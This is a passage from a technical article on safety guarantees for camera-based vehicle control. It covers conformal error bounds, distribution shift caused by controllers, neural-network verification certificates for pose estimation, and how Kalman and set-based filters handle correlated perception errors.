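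They simulated 4,000 runs of up to 90 steps, and used 500 to place the boundaries, 1,500 to compute the bounds, with a target of 95 per cent, and 2,000 for testing. The track is 1.8 units long. The table gives the width of the largest reachable set and the average time to compute the sets for one of 200 narrow ranges of starting positions.

| Error bound | Largest set | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
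| Constant | 0.939 | 1,066 s |
| Time-weighted | 0.225 | 1,044 s |
| Three optimised regions | 0.203 | 2,084 s |
| Seven equal regions | 0.203 | 9,745 s |
| Seven optimised regions | 0.115 | 5,249 s |

A constant bound is of little use because it allows the car to be almost anywhere on half the track. Seven well-placed regions give half the width of time-weighted bounds but take five times as long to compute. Placement matters, since five equal regions gave a width of 0.520, much wider than the time-weighted method's.

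Geng and colleagues repeated the comparison and used more runs to tune the time weights. The largest time-weighted set shrank to 0.177, so part of the state-dependent bounds' original advantage arose because the time weights had been poorly tuned. Seven regions still gave 0.115, but took 256 hours to compute instead of 48. Of the test runs, 95.2 per cent stayed within the state-dependent bounds and 94.2 per cent within the time-weighted ones. With calibration and test sets of this size, a result slightly below 95 per cent is within the expected spread.

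Their other study used a model of a one-tenth-scale racing car taking a corner between walls. A laser scanner measures 21 distances, and a network estimates the car's heading and position relative to a reference path. A particle filter, which tracks thousands of guesses about the car's state, then refines the estimate. The controller always steers fully left or fully right. They generated 4,000 five-second runs and used 1,000 to place the regions, 1,000 to compute the bounds and 2,000 for testing.

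| | Nine regions | Time-weighted |
|---|---|---|
| Total area of reachable sets | 2.456 m² | 2.469 m² |
| Guaranteed distance from the wall | 20.95 cm | 19.82 cm |
| Computing time | 212.5 hours | 195.5 hours |
| Test runs within the bounds | 97.5% | 94.6% |

The gain is small, at half a per cent of the area and about a centimetre of distance. Most of the branches came from the controller's abrupt steering rather than from the region boundaries. When Geng and colleagues limited the software to 25 branches per step, the calculation took 49 hours but guaranteed only 9 centimetres. With 100 branches, it took 109 hours and guaranteed the full 20.95 centimetres.

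The racing car result matters more because it accounts for the filter than because of the centimetre figure. Geng and colleagues bounded the error of the filtered estimate, which the controller acts on. They did not have to analyse how the filter carries errors from one scan to the next, because each calibration run already includes that effect.

The guarantee is modest, since up to one five-second run in 20 may break it. An hour contains 720 such runs, so to keep the failure probability for the whole hour at 5 per cent, engineers would need at least 14,399 calibration runs, even with a single region. Each run would also start where the last one ended, whereas the calibration runs all started in a 0.2-by-1-metre box in the first hallway.

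Counting failures can give a stronger result from the same data. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) describes this approach for controllers that switch between an ordinary policy and a safe one. If k of N independent runs fail, the probability that a new run is safe follows a beta distribution with parameters N − k and k + 1. If none of the racing car's 2,000 test runs had hit a wall, engineers could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 0.15 per cent of runs do. They would need the same assumption about how they draw the runs, but no reachability calculation.

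Unlike a count, reachable sets show where the vehicle could be at each moment. Waite and colleagues suggest using them to monitor a vehicle or to plan around it. But the original reason for separating perception from control was to let engineers change one without retesting the other, and an error bound from runs with one controller doesn't allow that.

### When the controller changes the data

The 95 per cent guarantee applies to new runs from the same distribution as the calibration runs. It no longer holds if the road, weather or camera changes. To show that the method copes with unfamiliar conditions, Waite and colleagues blurred the mountain car's images in both calibration and testing. The network had been trained without this blur. The experiment confirms that the guarantee doesn't depend on the network's training data, but it doesn't test changes after calibration.

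The controller can cause such a change by itself. Dixit, Mei and colleagues (2024) call this closed-loop distribution shift in *Perceive With Confidence*. Suppose engineers compute an error bound from runs with a robot's existing controller, then make the robot stay far enough from obstacles to allow for this error. The robot now takes different routes and sees obstacles from different angles, where perception may be worse, so the bound no longer applies.

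Waite and colleagues avoid the problem by calibrating with the same controller they verify and keeping it unchanged afterwards, so the data already include its reactions to perception errors and the states that result. They leave calibration with a different controller to future work. A different controller could be a problem for Geng and colleagues' method, which assigns any region that no run visited the lowest bound among its neighbours. This is harmless for the original controller, which hardly ever enters such regions, but a new controller that did would rely on a bound that is not based on any data from there.

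Dixit and colleagues make the bound independent of the controller by using the worst case over viewpoints. Their robot walks through rooms with chairs, and a network draws boxes around the obstacles it detects. For each of about 400 calibration rooms, they compute how far the boxes must grow to enclose all the visible parts of the true obstacles from every viewpoint. The exchangeable cases are the rooms, rather than frames or runs. With a target of 85 per cent, they had to move every face of the boxes outwards by 0.73 m. When they averaged over viewpoints instead, the faces moved only 0.02 m.

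In tests on a real four-legged robot in 30 room layouts, the larger boxes kept the robot safe in 90 per cent of trials. With the smaller boxes, it hit a chair in half of the trials. The calibration rooms were simulated, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover real rooms, but the result is encouraging.

Boxes that large could block every path, so the robot treats space as occupied only if all its views so far mark it as occupied. This is sound because, in at least 85 per cent of rooms, the boxes are right from every viewpoint at once. If each view were instead right 85 per cent of the time independently of the others, ten views would all be right in only about 20 per cent of cases, and combining them could remove a real chair from the occupied space. The method assumes that obstacles don't move and that the robot knows its own position. The guarantee covers only a fixed sample of positions that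 the planner can use, because checking all possible positions is infeasible.

### The cost of allowing for a shift

Another reply is to recalibrate after each change and add a margin for the next one. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, do this for a car among pedestrians who react to it. Their bound concerns the pedestrians' motion rather than perception errors, but the circularity is the same. The car's plan depends on the bound, and the pedestrians' behaviour depends on the plan. After running the current plan many times, they set

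next bound = current quantile + β × change in plan,

where β limits how far a change in the car's commands can move a pedestrian. The change in plan depends in turn on the change in the bound. The product κ of the two sensitivities plays the same role as G × S in robust control. It must be below 1 for their simple update formula to work and below one third for their proof that the bound settles down.

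In simulation, with a coverage target of 90 per cent, the method kept its coverage while the bound shrank. A bound calibrated only once, at the start, eventually contained almost none of the pedestrians' paths. Recalibrating without the margin also failed almost completely in the early rounds, but recovered once the plan stopped changing. Each round took 1,000 runs, so 20 rounds take 20,000. The method also needs a first plan that is already safe and a value for β, which depends on how strongly pedestrians react. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) extends the approach to controllers based on barrier and Lyapunov functions.

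Reweighting the calibration data can correct for a known shift, but the weights depend on how much more likely each case has become, which is hard to estimate in high dimensions. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) instead starts from a controller known to be safe and chooses a new one that keeps this increase in likelihood below a set cap. If no run becomes more than twice as likely, a failure probability of 5 per cent can rise to at most 10 per cent. A new controller that takes the vehicle somewhere the old one never went would exceed any such cap.

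Engineers can also build an allowance for an unknown shift into the bound, if they are willing to state its size. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications*, measure the shift ε in several ways. One is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the old and new distributions give to any event. For this measure, their formula amounts to replacing the 1 − δ quantile of the calibration scores with the quantile at

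(1 + 1/K)(1 − δ + ε).

For a 95 per cent guarantee (δ = 0.05) under a shift of ε = 0.03, engineers use roughly the 98th percentile instead of the 95th. If ε is 0.05 or more, this method's bound is infinite, because a shift of that size could make at least one run in 20 arbitrarily bad.

Small changes can use up that allowance. In one example, Zhao and colleagues raised the standard deviation of the noise in an F-16's simulated altitude from 3 feet to 3.5 and allowed for a shift of 0.142. Their target was only 80 per cent coverage, but allowing for the shift meant using about the 94th percentile of 2,000 calibration scores. The robust bound reached the target, while the ordinary one did not. With a target of 95 per cent, allowing for the same shift would have left no finite bound.

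The size of the shift is an assumption. *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift* (2024) likewise assumes that real runs stay within a stated distance of simulated ones. Estimating that distance takes runs from the new conditions, and engineers with enough of them could recalibrate instead. If a car calibrated in sunshine drives into fog, the distance could be close to 1, and no bound of this kind would apply.

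## Formal certificates for single frames

A statistical bound always leaves some probability that the next run will violate it. Verification tools for neural networks can prove that a property holds for every image in a set, but engineers must define that set in advance. Two kinds of proof matter for perception contracts. A local robustness certificate proves that the network's output changes by at most r when a given image varies within a stated set. A containment certificate proves that the camera's true pose (its position and orientation) lies in a set computed from the image.

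Only the containment certificate relates the network's output to the true state. A network that outputs "centred" for every image has perfect local robustness, with r equal to zero, but is useless for steering.

### Propagating bounds through a network

The stated set usually contains infinitely many images, so a tool can't test them one by one and instead passes the whole set through the network layer by layer. Each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and then, in most networks, replaces negative results with zero. The tool can compute a range for every output of a layer from the ranges of its inputs.

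Suppose a tiny network estimates a car's offset from the grey value p of a single pixel, which can vary between 0.4 and 0.6. One neuron computes 2p, another computes p + 0.2, and the output is the first minus the second, in metres. The first neuron ranges from 0.8 to 1.2 and the second from 0.6 to 0.8, so the output must be between 0 and 0.6. This bound is correct but wider than necessary, because it ignores the fact that both neurons depend on the same pixel. The output simplifies to p − 0.2, which ranges only from 0.2 to 0.4.

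Many tools track such dependencies with zonotopes, which express every value as a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns. With p = 0.5 + 0.1a, where a is between −1 and 1, the neurons become 1 + 0.2a and 0.7 + 0.1a, and the output is 0.3 + 0.1a. The network estimates 0.3 m for the unperturbed pixel, so r is 0.1 m with the zonotope and 0.3 m with plain ranges.

Zonotopes are not exact either. When a value can be negative or positive, replacing negative values with zero bends a straight line, and the tool has to enclose the bend in a slightly larger set. These enlargements accumulate from layer to layer. The final set contains every output the network can produce and usually some that it can't. If the whole set meets the requirement, so does the network. If part of the set violates it, either the network can violate it too or the enclosure is too loose. The tool can then split the set of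 images and check each part separately, which takes more computing time.

### Keypoints on a parked aircraft

In *Certifying Robustness of Learning-Based Keypoint Detection and Pose Estimation Methods* (2024), Luo, Wei and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Boeing applied such a tool to a system that estimates the pose of a parked airliner from an overhead photograph. The system's neural network detects 23 keypoints, which are points on the aircraft whose 3D positions are known. For each keypoint it produces a heatmap, a grid of scores that peaks at the keypoint's estimated location in the image. A conventional algorithm then finds the pose that best fits the 23 locations.

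Luo and colleagues built each set of images from every blend of an original photograph and up to four altered copies, for example with a vehicle or a person pasted in. Blending works well for lighting, because mixing a slightly darker copy with a slightly lighter one covers every brightness in between. It is less natural for objects, because blending a picture of a truck on the left with one of a truck on the right shows two faint trucks instead of one in the middle. They acknowledge that their sets don't cover movement of the aircraft or changes in the camera's viewpoint.

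The estimated pose had to be within 10 degrees of the truth on each axis of rotation, within 4 metres in two directions and within 20 metres in the third. They measured from the labelled truth, so this tolerance includes the nominal error. To use standard tools, they converted it into a separate pixel tolerance for each keypoint. The conversion relies on a linear approximation, so the guarantee for the pose is not fully formal. When they tested about 15 million sets of keypoints with the largest errors allowed, 0.1 per cent gave a pose outside the tolerance. The proof also assumes that each heatmap is symmetric around a single peak, which their measurements support only approximately.

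Separate tolerances also rule out much of the error that the pose could tolerate, because errors in two keypoints can cancel out and a method that checks each keypoint alone can't take this into account. *From Decoupled to Coupled* (Luo and Liu, 2026) sets one joint limit for all 23 keypoints. Its method computes a zonotope that contains every heatmap the network can produce for the set of images. A solver then searches the zonotope for heatmaps whose peaks break the joint limit. If there are none, the method certifies the image. If the solver finds some, the result is unknown, because the real network may never produce them. The search would involve about 94,000 yes-or-no variables, one for each pixel of each heatmap. Discarding pixels that cannot affect the result reduced this to about 50 on average when the pasted objects were beside the aircraft, and to around 1,000 when they overlapped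 it.

Luo and Liu compared the two methods on the same 200 photographs. The network they used has about 657,000 parameters and takes images of only 64 by 64 pixels. The table shows the results with one object pasted beside the aircraft. The testing column gives the number of photographs for which all 100 random blends met the requirement.

| Tolerance | Originals within tolerance | Passed testing | Certified, separate limits | Certified, joint limit |
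|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10°, 4/4/20 m | 200 | 200 | 95 | 199 |
| 5°, 2/2/10 m | 198 | 198 | 0 | 196 |
| 2°, 0.8/0.8/4 m | 190 | 190 | 0 | 136 |
| 1°, 0.4/0.4/2 m | 97 | 86 | 0 | 10 |

The joint limit is a large improvement, but the last row shows that the method is still far from the accuracy a lane keeper needs. In 103 of the 200 photographs, the nominal error exceeded the strictest tolerance before anyone pasted in an object, so no verification tool can certify those images. Of the other 97, the joint method certified 10. Even the strictest tolerance allows an error of 0.4 metres, which is more than the lane keeper's uniform bound.

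Objects that covered part of the aircraft made certification harder. At the loosest tolerance, the joint method certified 95 per cent of the photographs with one such object and 52 per cent of those with four. It averaged 9 to 37 seconds per image when the objects were beside the aircraft and 24 to 253 seconds when they overlapped it. Also at the loosest tolerance, it certified at least 99 per cent of the photographs for brightness changes of up to 2 levels out of 255 and contrast changes of up to 1 per cent, which are small compared with the changes a passing cloud can cause.

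Larger networks take longer to certify. The 2024 study also tried a ResNet-18 with 12 million parameters and images of 256 by 256 pixels. With a tolerance of 15 degrees and 6, 6 and 30 metres, it certified about 94 per cent of the images against three-pixel-wide squares of random pixels. This took an average of 5 minutes per image when the squares were away from the aircraft and 26 minutes when they covered keypoints.

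### From a certificate to a contract

Suppose the lane keeper's camera takes an image at a spot where engineers have measured the true offset. The network's estimate is off by 0.15 m, and a certificate proves that the estimate moves by at most 0.12 m for any image in the perturbation set. For each of those images,

total error ≤ nominal error + r = 0.15 m + 0.12 m = 0.27 m.

This meets the 0.3 m bound that follows from the lane keeper's invariant. The calculation assumes the true offset is constant across the perturbation set, as it is when only the lighting changes.

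The direction of the nominal error matters if the contract depends on the state. At the left edge of its range, 0.5 m from the centre, the lane keeper tolerates errors from −0.3 m to 1.3 m. If the network overstates the offset by 0.4 m there, the certificate limits the error to between 0.28 and 0.52 m, which is within the tolerated range. If it understates the offset by 0.2 m, the error could reach −0.32 m, so the certificate cannot rule out a violation. A tighter certificate might do so, but none can if the network understates the offset by more than 0.3 m on the original image.

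This reasoning establishes conformance only for one image and its perturbation set. Even a tool fast enough to certify every new image on the road would provide only r, because calculating the nominal error requires the true offset, which the car doesn't have. An image with an r of 0.12 m can still have a nominal error of one metre.

It is hard to cover the states between test images by certifying more images. Suppose a certificate allowed every pixel to change by up to 2 brightness levels out of 255, independently of the others. At the edge of a lane marking, where the brightness jumps by perhaps 200 levels, shifting the picture by a hundredth of a pixel already changes the brightness by 2 levels. For a marking 10 metres ahead and a camera with a focal length of 533 pixels, moving the camera 0.19 millimetres sideways or turning it by a thousandth of a degree causes that shift. Hsieh and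 colleagues tested offsets of up to 1.2 metres and headings of up to 15 degrees. Covering that range would take about 90 million certificates for one position along one road in one lighting condition. At 20 seconds each, one computer would need more than 50 years. The lane keeper's next image, taken 14 centimetres further along the road, would need its own set of certificates.

The scene can also change in ways that the perturbation set does not include, such as rain on the lens or a repainted line. Engineers can add pictures of rain to the blend, but they have to anticipate each such change, and a larger set makes the proof harder.

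### Certificates from the geometry of the scene

Engineers can avoid sampling images if they can calculate what the camera would see from every pose. They can do this for a flat object of known shape, such as a road sign or runway markings, if they reduce the image to black and white.

The calculation uses the pinhole camera model. If a corner of the sign is X metres to the right of the camera's axis and Z metres ahead, it appears

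f × X / Z

pixels to the right of the image centre, where f is the focal length in pixels. The same formula gives its height in the image. With f = 533, a corner 0.2 m to the right and 1 m ahead appears 107 pixels from the centre. If the camera backs away to 1.5 m, the corner moves to 71 pixels. Turning the camera changes X and Z in a known way. Software projects all the corners like this, joins them up and switches on the pixels inside the outline. None of this requires training.

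Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry (2026), in *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models*, used such a model to train a network that estimates the pose from the image. They then tested the network on a regular grid of poses, 1.58 million of them for a slow-vehicle sign, and recorded the largest error ε. Their theorem extends the result to the poses between the grid points:

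error ≤ ε + (δ + η)(L_c × L_n + 1).

Here η is the grid spacing, L_c limits how fast the image changes as the camera moves, and L_n limits how fast the network's output changes with the image. Two poses that produce the same image can be at most δ apart. Leaving δ aside, the argument is that every pose is within η of a grid pose, so the images at those two poses differ by at most L_c × η and the network's estimates by at most L_n × L_c × η. Dean and colleagues' error bound relies on a similar smoothness argument.

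If up to n pixels are wrong, the bound grows by L_n × √n. For the sign, L_n is 0.165, so 3,072 wrong pixels, or 1 per cent of the image, add about 9 millimetres. The wrong pixels can be clustered or scattered, and they can be the same ones in every frame, so the noise allowance needs no assumption about error correlation. Santa Cruz and colleagues note that a large object in front of the sign or a general change in the light would exceed any such allowance.

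For the sign, at distances of 0.35 to 1.5 metres, they report a bound of 434 millimetres and 21.8 degrees. For a model of runway markings 30 centimetres long, at distances of 1.2 to 4 metres, the bound is 2,033 millimetres and 31.5 degrees, which is too loose for most purposes. Most of each bound is the network's largest error on the grid, 375 millimetres for the sign and 1,963 for the markings. The allowance for poses between grid points adds only 58 and 70 millimetres respectively, so a better network would tighten the bounds far more than a finer grid would.

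The median error was much smaller, at 57 millimetres for the sign. A conventional geometric method had a median error of only 3.7 millimetres, but it found a usable pose for just 84 per cent of the test images, and on those its orientation was wrong by up to 66 degrees. The network returned an estimate for every image, and its orientation was never wrong by more than 11.5 degrees. The network is more useful for a safety proof because the proof has to assume the worst error.

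But the published bounds do not yet follow from the theorem. Santa Cruz and colleagues set δ to zero because no two poses on the grid produced the same image, but they also point out that poses less than a pixel apart must sometimes produce the same image, so δ is larger than zero, though probably small. They set L_c to 1, but there is no limit on how fast a black-and-white image can change, because a pixel flips all at once however little the camera moves. From a metre away, moving the camera 50 millimetres sideways shifts the sign by 27 pixels and flips roughly 10,000 pixels if the sign is a solid shape. The theorem measures the change in an image by the square root of the number of flipped pixels, which is about 100 here, while an L_c of 1 allows only 50. Correcting this would probably add no more than a few centimetres to the sign's bound. A proof would need a limit on how many pixels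 can flip between neighbouring grid poses.

### Computing the set of possible poses

Ladner, Shoukry and Althoff (2026), in *Perception with Guarantees*, do without a trained network. Their method uses the same camera model to rule out poses that cannot explain the image:

1. Before operation, it divides the range of possible poses into boxes. For each box, it computes every pixel that the target could cover from any pose in the box.
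2. When an image arrives, it discards the boxes that cannot account for the lit pixels, apart from the allowed noise.
3. For each remaining box, it computes the region of the image in which each corner of the target could appear. The true corner must be in one of the lit pixels in that region, which rules out part of the box.
4. It returns what is left of all the boxes.

No step removes a pose that could have produced the image, so the true pose must be in the result. The computed set contained the true pose for all 100 randomly chosen poses in simulated landings and for all 138 real images of a slow-vehicle sign. Each image took about 2 to 3.4 seconds to process in MATLAB, and about 40 to 70 new images would arrive in that time at 20 frames per second. Ladner and colleagues expect a more efficient implementation to be much faster.

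A containment set bounds the total error without a label, which a local robustness certificate cannot do. If the set allows offsets from 0.3 to 0.7 m, an estimate of 0.5 m is wrong by at most 0.2 m, and the car can calculate this bound on the road.

The sets are larger than their share of the volume suggests. After some noise removal, the average set for the real sign took up 1.17 per cent of the volume of possible poses. A pose has six coordinates, and if the set shrank equally in all of them, it would still span 48 per cent of each range. Distance ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 metres, so it would be uncertain by about half a metre. Without noise removal, the average set took up 5.5 per cent of the volume, which would be 62 per cent of each range under the same assumption.

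The proof also assumes that the target is clearly visible, that it is the only object of interest, and that no more than a set number of pixels are wrong. For the real images, Ladner and colleagues set that limit at 3,072 pixels, based on the noise they measured in their own recordings. The proof further assumes that noise never switches off a pixel along the target's edge. This is plausible for the event-based camera they used, which records changes in brightness and so responds strongly to edges. They acknowledge that bad weather can hide a target and that someone could tamper with it.

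Santa Cruz and colleagues relax the requirement of an empty background. They divide the poses into regions and give each region a mask that hides every pixel the target cannot cover from any pose in that region. The proof requires that little clutter remains inside the mask for the region containing the true pose. When the method tolerates noise, it can mistake another object for the target unless every other object looks different enough from the target. In a test with 27 regions, the network processed all the masked images in about 4 milliseconds, well under the 40 milliseconds between frames of the 25-frame-per-second camera.

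### How the guarantees differ

Conformance and certificates all contain the words "for every", but these quantifiers range over different things. Let C(x) be all the images that the camera can capture in state x, and N(I) the network's estimate for image I. With M(x) again as the set of allowed estimates, conformance requires that

for every state x and every image I in C(x), N(I) is in M(x).

A local robustness certificate for an image I₀ with perturbation set P(I₀) establishes that

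for every image I in P(I₀), N(I) is within r of N(I₀).

The second statement does not mention a state at all. Adding the measured truth for I₀ introduces a single one.

| Guarantee | States | Images | What holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformance to a contract | Every state the vehicle can reach | Every image the camera can capture there | The contract allows the estimate |
| Local robustness | None | A set around one chosen image | The output moves by at most r |
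| Local robustness with a label | The state where the image was taken | A set around that image | The error is at most the nominal error plus r |
| Containment | Every pose in a chosen region | Every image close enough to the calculated one | The computed set contains the true pose |

Local certificates could in principle establish conformance if every image in C(x) lay in the perturbation set of some certified image whose certificate guaranteed an estimate within M(x). Checking this would require describing C(x), which Astorga and colleagues consider impossible for real cameras.

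Containment certificates come closer to a contract because they cover a continuous range of states, including unsampled ones. But they replace C(x) with the set of images that differ from the calculated one in a limited number of pixels, so conformance depends on whether real images stay within that limit. This is a simpler question than whether a large network is accurate, and engineers can investigate it by counting the pixels that differ. They can do this only for the images they have, though, so the argument still relies on sampling.

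### What certificates add to testing

A certificate covers every image in its perturbation set, while random tests can miss failures. If 1 per cent of the blends of a photograph would mislead the network, a test with 100 random blends would miss all of them 37 per cent of the time. Such a photograph could not be certified, and certification needs no assumption about how likely each blend is. With four objects pasted over the aircraft, all 126 photographs that Luo and Liu tested at the loosest tolerance passed the random test, but their method certified only 65. The other 61 may be equally safe, or some may have misleading blends that the test missed.

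This advantage matters most for perturbations that are rare or chosen by an attacker, since random sampling often misses both. Certificates also help during design. The drop from 95 to 52 per cent as more objects covered the aircraft suggests where the network is sensitive, although looser enclosures probably explain part of the drop.

The main objection is that the proofs cover little of what happens on a road. The local certificates allow brightness changes of less than 1 per cent, or a few pasted objects, in pictures of a single aircraft type. The containment certificates allow larger changes in pose but need a target with a known shape. Runway markings and road signs follow published standards, so these certificates are a reasonable basis for an automated landing. They help little with worn lane markings or with pedestrians, who have no fixed outline. Ladner and colleagues describe neural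 network verification as limited to local robustness, and attribute the lack of global guarantees to the networks' black-box nature.

Even if a tool certified 99.5 per cent of the frames in a drive, as the joint method did for some sets of photographs, a camera with 20 frames per second would produce an uncertified frame every ten seconds on average. The estimate in that frame may be good, but the vehicle has no proof of it and cannot get one from the frames before and after without a motion model. Santa Cruz and colleagues suggest intersecting the certified set from each image with the set of poses that the vehicle's motion allows. They leave the analysis of how uncertainty develops over several frames to future work.

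## What filters and trackers do to per-frame errors

A per-frame certificate bounds the network's error on each image, but the controller often acts on a filter's estimate, which also depends on earlier images. The filter and the kind of guarantee determine how far the bound still applies to that estimate.

### A worst-case bound and a constant-gain filter

One of the simplest filters has a constant gain. It predicts the car's offset from the previous estimate and the steering command, then moves this prediction a fixed fraction a of the way towards the network's new measurement. If the prediction adds no error of its own, the error of the estimate after image k is

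e(k) = (1 − a) e(k − 1) + a v(k),

where v(k) is the network's error in that image. With a = 0.2, the new error is four fifths of the old one plus a fifth of the network's.

Suppose the network is never off by more than 0.3 m and the filter starts within 0.3 m of the truth. The filter's next error is at most 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.3 m, and so is every later one. This bound depends only on the size of each network error, so it holds whether errors are scattered or last for minutes. Engineers can still use the induction behind a perception contract by adding the filter's error to the state and showing at each step that the car stays in its invariant and the filter's error stays within 0.3 m. But the filter doesn't improve the worst case, because a constant error of 0.3 m passes through it unchanged.

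It can even make the worst case worse, since real predictions do add error. In the hand-worked lane keeper, which corrects half its estimated offset, wind can move the car 0.1 m per image, and the filter's prediction leaves this out. If the network's error is at most V and the wind moves the car by at most D, the filter's error can reach

V + D (1 − a) / a,

which is V + 0.4 m for a = 0.2. This is not just a pessimistic bound. With a perfect network and a steady wind to the left, the estimate settles 0.4 m behind the truth and the car settles 0.6 m from the lane centre, outside its 0.5 m invariant. With a = 0.5, the lag is only 0.1 m, but the network may then be wrong by at most 0.2 m instead of 0.3 m. A filter that also estimates the wind would lag less.

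When a contract allows different errors in different states, a filter can also carry an error from a state where it is harmless into one where it isn't. At the lane centre, the lane keeper tolerates an understatement of 0.8 m. Suppose the network makes that error in the first image and the filter, with a = 0.2, starts from it. The controller moves the car 0.4 m to the left and the wind adds 0.1 m, which puts the car at the edge of its invariant. The second measurement is perfect, so without a filter the car would return to 0.35 m or less. But the filter estimates that the car is 0.22 m to the right of the centre, so the controller steers further left. The car can then reach 0.71 m, outside its invariant, even though the network satisfied the contract in both frames.

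### When correlation matters

Engineers use filters because typical errors are much smaller than the worst case, and averaging reduces them. How much it reduces them depends on error correlation. If successive network errors have correlation ρ, which fades geometrically over longer gaps, the variance of the filtered error is the network's error variance multiplied by

a / (2 − a) × (1 + (1 − a)ρ) / (1 − (1 − a)ρ).

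For a = 0.2 and independent errors, filtering reduces the standard deviation of the error to 0.33 times that of the network's error. If consecutive errors have a correlation of 0.9, filtering reduces it only to 0.83 times.

Correlation between per-frame errors matters when a guarantee is a rate, such as 99 per cent of frames within the bound. A 1 m error in a single frame shifts the filtered estimate by 0.2 m, but ten such frames in a row shift it by 0.89 m. An engineer who wrongly assumes that errors are independent will also misjudge the remaining risk. A band of three standard deviations, calculated on that assumption, would cover 99.7 per cent of normally distributed errors, but with a correlation of 0.9 it covers only about 77 per cent.

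Correlation has the opposite effect when the controller uses speed. Suppose a car measures its distance to the vehicle ahead 10 times a second, always to within 0.1 m, and computes the relative speed from successive measurements. If one measurement is 0.1 m too short and the next is 0.1 m too long, the computed change in distance is off by 0.2 m over a tenth of a second, so the speed is off by 2 m/s. A constant error would cancel out. The table shows both effects for network errors with a standard deviation of 5 cm.

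| Correlation of successive errors | Filtered position, a = 0.2 | Speed from successive frames |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.7 cm | 0.71 m/s |
| 0.5 | 2.5 cm | 0.50 m/s |
| 0.9 | 4.1 cm | 0.22 m/s |
| 0.99 | 4.9 cm | 0.07 m/s |

A 10 cm position error that produces a 2 m/s speed error can make a car seriously misjudge how far the vehicle ahead needs to stop. If the car estimates that vehicle's speed at 17 m/s instead of 15 m/s, it will expect the vehicle to need 24.1 m to stop under braking of 6 m/s² instead of 18.8 m, an error of more than 5 m.

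Comparing images taken further apart in time reduces the speed error but adds delay. If the vehicle ahead brakes at 6 m/s², its average speed over the last W seconds is 3W m/s higher than its current speed. The total error can then reach 0.2/W + 3W m/s, which is at least 1.5 m/s for every choice of W. A contract for position alone is therefore not enough for a controller that needs speed. The contract would also have to limit how much the error changes between frames, which a per-frame certificate does not do. With a limit of 2 centimetres per frame, the speed from successive frames would be wrong by at most 0.2 m/s, plus the effect of braking.

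### The Kalman filter and coloured noise

The Kalman filter computes its gain, the weight it gives a new measurement, from a running estimate of its own uncertainty called the covariance. The gain is larger when the prediction is uncertain and the sensor is accurate. For linear systems, no other linear filter has a smaller average squared error, provided that the noise has zero mean and is white, meaning that errors at different times are uncorrelated. Noise that is correlated over time is called coloured.

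In the linear case, the filter's covariance depends on the assumed noise, not on the measured values. If the network gets stuck outputting "centred", the filter's estimated uncertainty shrinks just as it would with good images.

The standard remedy is to add the noise to the state. Behera and Kenley (2025), in *Influence Diagrams for Robust Multi-Target Tracking*, give the equations for noise that follows

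v(k) = ρ v(k − 1) + ξ(k),

where ξ is white. For the lane keeper, the filter would estimate the offset y and the network's current error v, and treat each measurement as y + v. It can tell them apart because they evolve differently: the offset changes with the steering, while the error fades by a factor of ρ per frame. The noise that remains, ξ, is white, so the usual formulas apply again. *Kalman Filtering with Gaussian Processes Measurement Noise* (2019) traces this approach to Bryson and Henrikson. A later alternative subtracts ρ times the previous measurement from the current one, which cancels the persistent part of the noise, and the two approaches are theoretically equivalent.

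Neither approach removes a constant bias. Suppose a repainted line makes the network overstate the offset by 0.2 m for several minutes. If the camera reports 0.5 m, the car could be at 0.3 m with an error of 0.2 m, or at 0.5 m with no error, and both cases would produce the same measurements after any steering command. The Schmidt–Kalman filter includes the possible effect of such a bias in the covariance without estimating the bias itself. This requires engineers to know how large the bias can be, which is again a conformance question.

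They also need to know ρ. *An Adaptive Kalman Filter that Learns the Coloring Dynamics* (2026) notes that engineers rarely know this kind of model in advance, though it deals with disturbances to the motion, not sensor noise. Its method learns the model during operation by adjusting it until the differences between predicted and actual measurements look like white noise. Applied to a camera, this kind of check would not detect a constant bias, because the predictions soon include the bias and the differences average zero.

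Behera and Kenley measured how noise correlation affects tracking error in a simulation with two moving objects. The standard tracker's error rose from about 4 m with nearly white noise to over 12 m at a correlation of 0.9, although its state included the noise. Part of this rise occurred because they kept the standard deviation of ξ at 3 m, so the total noise grew from 3 m without correlation to 6.9 m at 0.9. At the same correlation, a version that avoids inverting a matrix had an error of only about 6.3 m. The two versions give the same results with white noise, and Behera and Kenley attribute the gap at 0.9 to numerical instability.

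A wrong noise model increased the error more. In one test, the true correlation was 0.95 and the true standard deviation of ξ was 1.5 m, but the filters assumed 0.9 and 0.5 m. The standard tracker's error stayed below about 6 m for 120 steps, then passed 45 m by step 200. Perception errors are unlikely to follow any fixed model for long, since errors caused by a patch of fog and by a worn line last for different lengths of time.

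Nonlinear measurements make the reported uncertainty even less reliable. *Mitigating Overconfidence in Nonlinear Kalman Filters via Covariance Recalibration* (Jiang, Shi and Moura, 2024) proves that, under assumptions about the approximation errors, the usual update tends to underestimate the covariance. The underestimation gets worse as sensors improve, because approximation errors then make up more of the total error. In some cases the actual error grows as the sensor noise falls. A Kalman filter's covariance is therefore useful for tuning, but it can't serve as the error bound in a safety proof.

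### Observers that carry a set of possible errors

A set-based observer replaces the covariance with a set that must contain the true error. It needs only a bound on the noise, which can have any mean and any correlation. *Robust Model Predictive Control Design for Autonomous Vehicles with Perception-based Observers* (Niknejad, Sankar and colleagues, 2025) combines such an observer with a model predictive controller, which plans several steps ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again.

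The method represents the sets of possible errors as constrained zonotopes, zonotopes with extra equations that allow asymmetric shapes. It computes every error possible after the next step from the current set, the bound on the network's error and the bound on disturbances. A solver then looks for an observer gain that makes this new set fit inside a shrunken copy of the current one. If it finds one, the error can never leave the original set. The controller tightens its planning limits by this set and by a second set that covers deviations from the plan.

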